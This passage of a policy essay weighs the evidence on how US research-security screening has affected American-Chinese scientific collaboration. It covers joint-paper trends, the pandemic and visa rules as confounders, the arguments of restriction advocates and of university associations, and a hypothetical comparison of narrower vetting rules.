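The results of Aghion and colleagues and of Flynn and colleagues on Chinese research conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different groups. Aghion and colleagues studied researchers who lost American partners, whereas Flynn and colleagues averaged over all researchers in China, most of whom never had American partners. Neither study separates defence laboratories from other laboratories.

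### Joint papers since 2019

American and Chinese scientists wrote more papers together almost every year until about 2020. An analysis of Scopus data that *Nature* published in 2022 found that the number fell for the first time in 2021, and that the number of authors who listed addresses in both countries dropped by more than 20 per cent in three years. Hu cites a November 2025 report from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, which found that the number of joint papers fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024. If the number was still rising in 2019, it must have fallen by more than 20 per cent from its peak.

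Some of the decline probably does not reflect less collaboration, since some papers count as joint only because one author has posts in both countries. When investigators began to treat the second post as suspicious, many scientists had good reason to give it up or stop listing it, and the same research then counted as American. A more accurate count would separate these papers from those with different authors in each country.

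Collaboration in AI looks different. For a December 2025 WIRED article, *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, Will Knight counted the papers accepted at NeurIPS with authors at institutions in both the US and China.

| Year | Accepted papers | Joint US-Chinese papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

The number of collaborative papers rose by 5 per cent, but their share fell by about a tenth because the conference grew faster. Someone could quote the first figure to show that AI ties were healthy, or the second to show the reverse. Two years of one conference are weak evidence of a trend, and researchers submitted the 2025 papers more than a year before the NSF announced its ban.

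Top researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American universities and companies in 2019, and found 87 still working at American institutions. These researchers have the most to lose by leaving, so the figure is a poor guide to what students will do. China also now trains more of its own researchers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

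### The pandemic, visas and China's growth

Screening was only one of several changes after 2018. The pandemic stopped most travel in 2020, and China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, much longer than most countries. A comparison with scientists whose partners are in Germany or Japan removes the pandemic's worldwide effect but not the effect of China's longer closure. Flynn and colleagues' findings on students are cleaner evidence because they stop in 2019, before the pandemic. In the NIH study, the larger fall in fields with more NIH money suggests that the investigations played a part, although biomedical scientists were also the ones who dropped other work to study the virus.

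The effects of visa rules are harder to separate from those of screening, because some visa rules are themselves a form of screening. Since June 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to bodies that support military-civil fusion. Consular officers use much the same public records as research offices to decide which universities count as such bodies. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. If a joint paper is never written because a student could not get a visa, that is an effect of screening, even if no funding agency saw a proposal.

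China's growth also affects the figures. In 2005, a Chinese computer scientist often needed an American partner for equipment, money or a route into a good journal. Many no longer do, so American co-authorships would have become a smaller part of their work under any policy. Beijing also told universities in 2020 to stop rewarding staff so heavily for papers in international journals, and its 2021 data law made it harder to send data abroad. China's growth should reduce its joint papers with Britain and Germany too, so if those with the United States fall much more steeply, the extra decline can be attributed to American policy or Beijing's response to it.

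Scrutiny almost certainly discouraged Chinese students from coming to the United States before the pandemic, and it probably made scientists with Chinese ties somewhat less productive. Nobody can yet say how much of the fall in joint papers since 2021 is due to scrutiny.

### The case for restriction and the case against

Stoff and colleagues make the strongest case for restriction. By their count, the number of papers that Americans wrote with designated defence laboratories fell only modestly in 2024, three years after a presidential memorandum told agencies to protect federally funded research. A basic internet search or a look at ASPI's tracker would have identified many of those laboratories, so Stoff and colleagues conclude that universities either failed to check or ignored what they found. Each agency now does its own vetting, or none, and they want one federal centre to vet all grants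 by a single standard. They also want Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act.

There is good evidence that universities did not check, but the evidence that the rules have failed is weaker because, as the study notes, papers can reflect work from several years earlier. A 2024 paper may describe experiments from 2021, so a modest fall in joint papers in 2024 is about what one would expect if a policy had just begun to work. Joint papers published in 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test of the rules.

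The two main university associations, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), argue against further restrictions. The AAU and other groups argued that the SAFE Research Act would hinder American research and that much of what its supporters want is already law. The AAU's list of existing measures includes a ban on Pentagon money for universities that do basic research with institutions on the Section 1286 list, and a requirement that the Pentagon examine awards periodically. Defenders of collaboration, including experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026), add that restrictions cause a "steady erosion" that harms both American and Chinese interests.

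Hu argues that restriction cannot hold Chinese science back, because it kept rising while joint papers fell. This doesn't follow, because nobody knows how fast it would have risen with more American partners, and the results of Aghion and colleagues suggest it would have risen somewhat faster. Supporters of restriction can cite that study as evidence that their policy works, but it measured ordinary Chinese researchers, and nobody says the policy is meant to slow down work such as cancer research.

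The Pentagon adds universities to its list on known dates, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing Fudan, listed in July 2026, with a similar Chinese university that stayed off. If German and British co-authors replaced Fudan's American ones and its papers stayed as good, the United States would have lost a partner without slowing Fudan's research. If Fudan's work stalled, restriction would have had some effect, and the next step would be to look at defence laboratories alone, including their patents and their contracts with the Chinese military. Researchers could also compare American groups that lost a Fudan partner with similar groups that did not. If the groups that lost a partner recovered within a few years, the AAU and APLU would have a weaker case.

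Even that would not settle everything, because publication databases can't show the benefit that matters most to Stoff and colleagues, which is China building a weapon later or building a worse one. Someone who thinks that China getting a better weapon, or getting it sooner, could decide a war will accept a lot of harm to ordinary science to reduce a small chance of it. Someone who reads the same tables but thinks published basic research rarely matters to weapons will not.

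### Narrower rules

Both sides could agree in part if the rules were narrower. In a hypothetical example comparing four versions of the rules, an agency receives 200 proposals for work with listed Chinese universities, and in ten of them the partner belongs to a defence laboratory.

| Rule | Proposals stopped | With a defence laboratory | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work with the listed universities | 200 | 10 | 190 |
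| No work with them in sensitive fields | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| No work with designated defence laboratories | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Reviewers read every proposal and decide | 14 | 9 | 5 |

The laboratory rule blocks no innocent projects here, but it misses three partners who named only their university. It also requires someone to keep a list up to date in Chinese. Jeffrey Stoff has argued for a version of this rule, in which governments would by default refuse any partner that belongs to the military or a state arms company, or that China officially designates for defence research. The Pentagon already takes this approach in its entry for Huazhong.

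The effect of a field rule depends on how broadly the agency defines the field. A rule covering "artificial intelligence" would include software that reads X-rays, while one covering "target recognition" would allow work on the general object-detection methods that target recognition depends on. Canada's list combines restrictions by field and by institution, so it does not affect a historian at a listed university.

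Reading every proposal gives the best balance in the table but takes the most work. Reviewers have to study 200 files, and the Pentagon, for one, has been short of reviewers. Reviewers also judge differently, and applicants can't predict the decision. The NSF's abandoned approach worked roughly like this, and so do the Pentagon's waivers.

An agency could combine these approaches by refusing designated laboratories by default and having reviewers read the remaining proposals in sensitive fields, which number at most 40 in the example. All other proposals would go ahead. Under that rule, the agency would refuse the machine-vision laboratory, a decision justified by information on the laboratory's own website, and the linguist at Shanghai Jiao Tong could continue with the paper.
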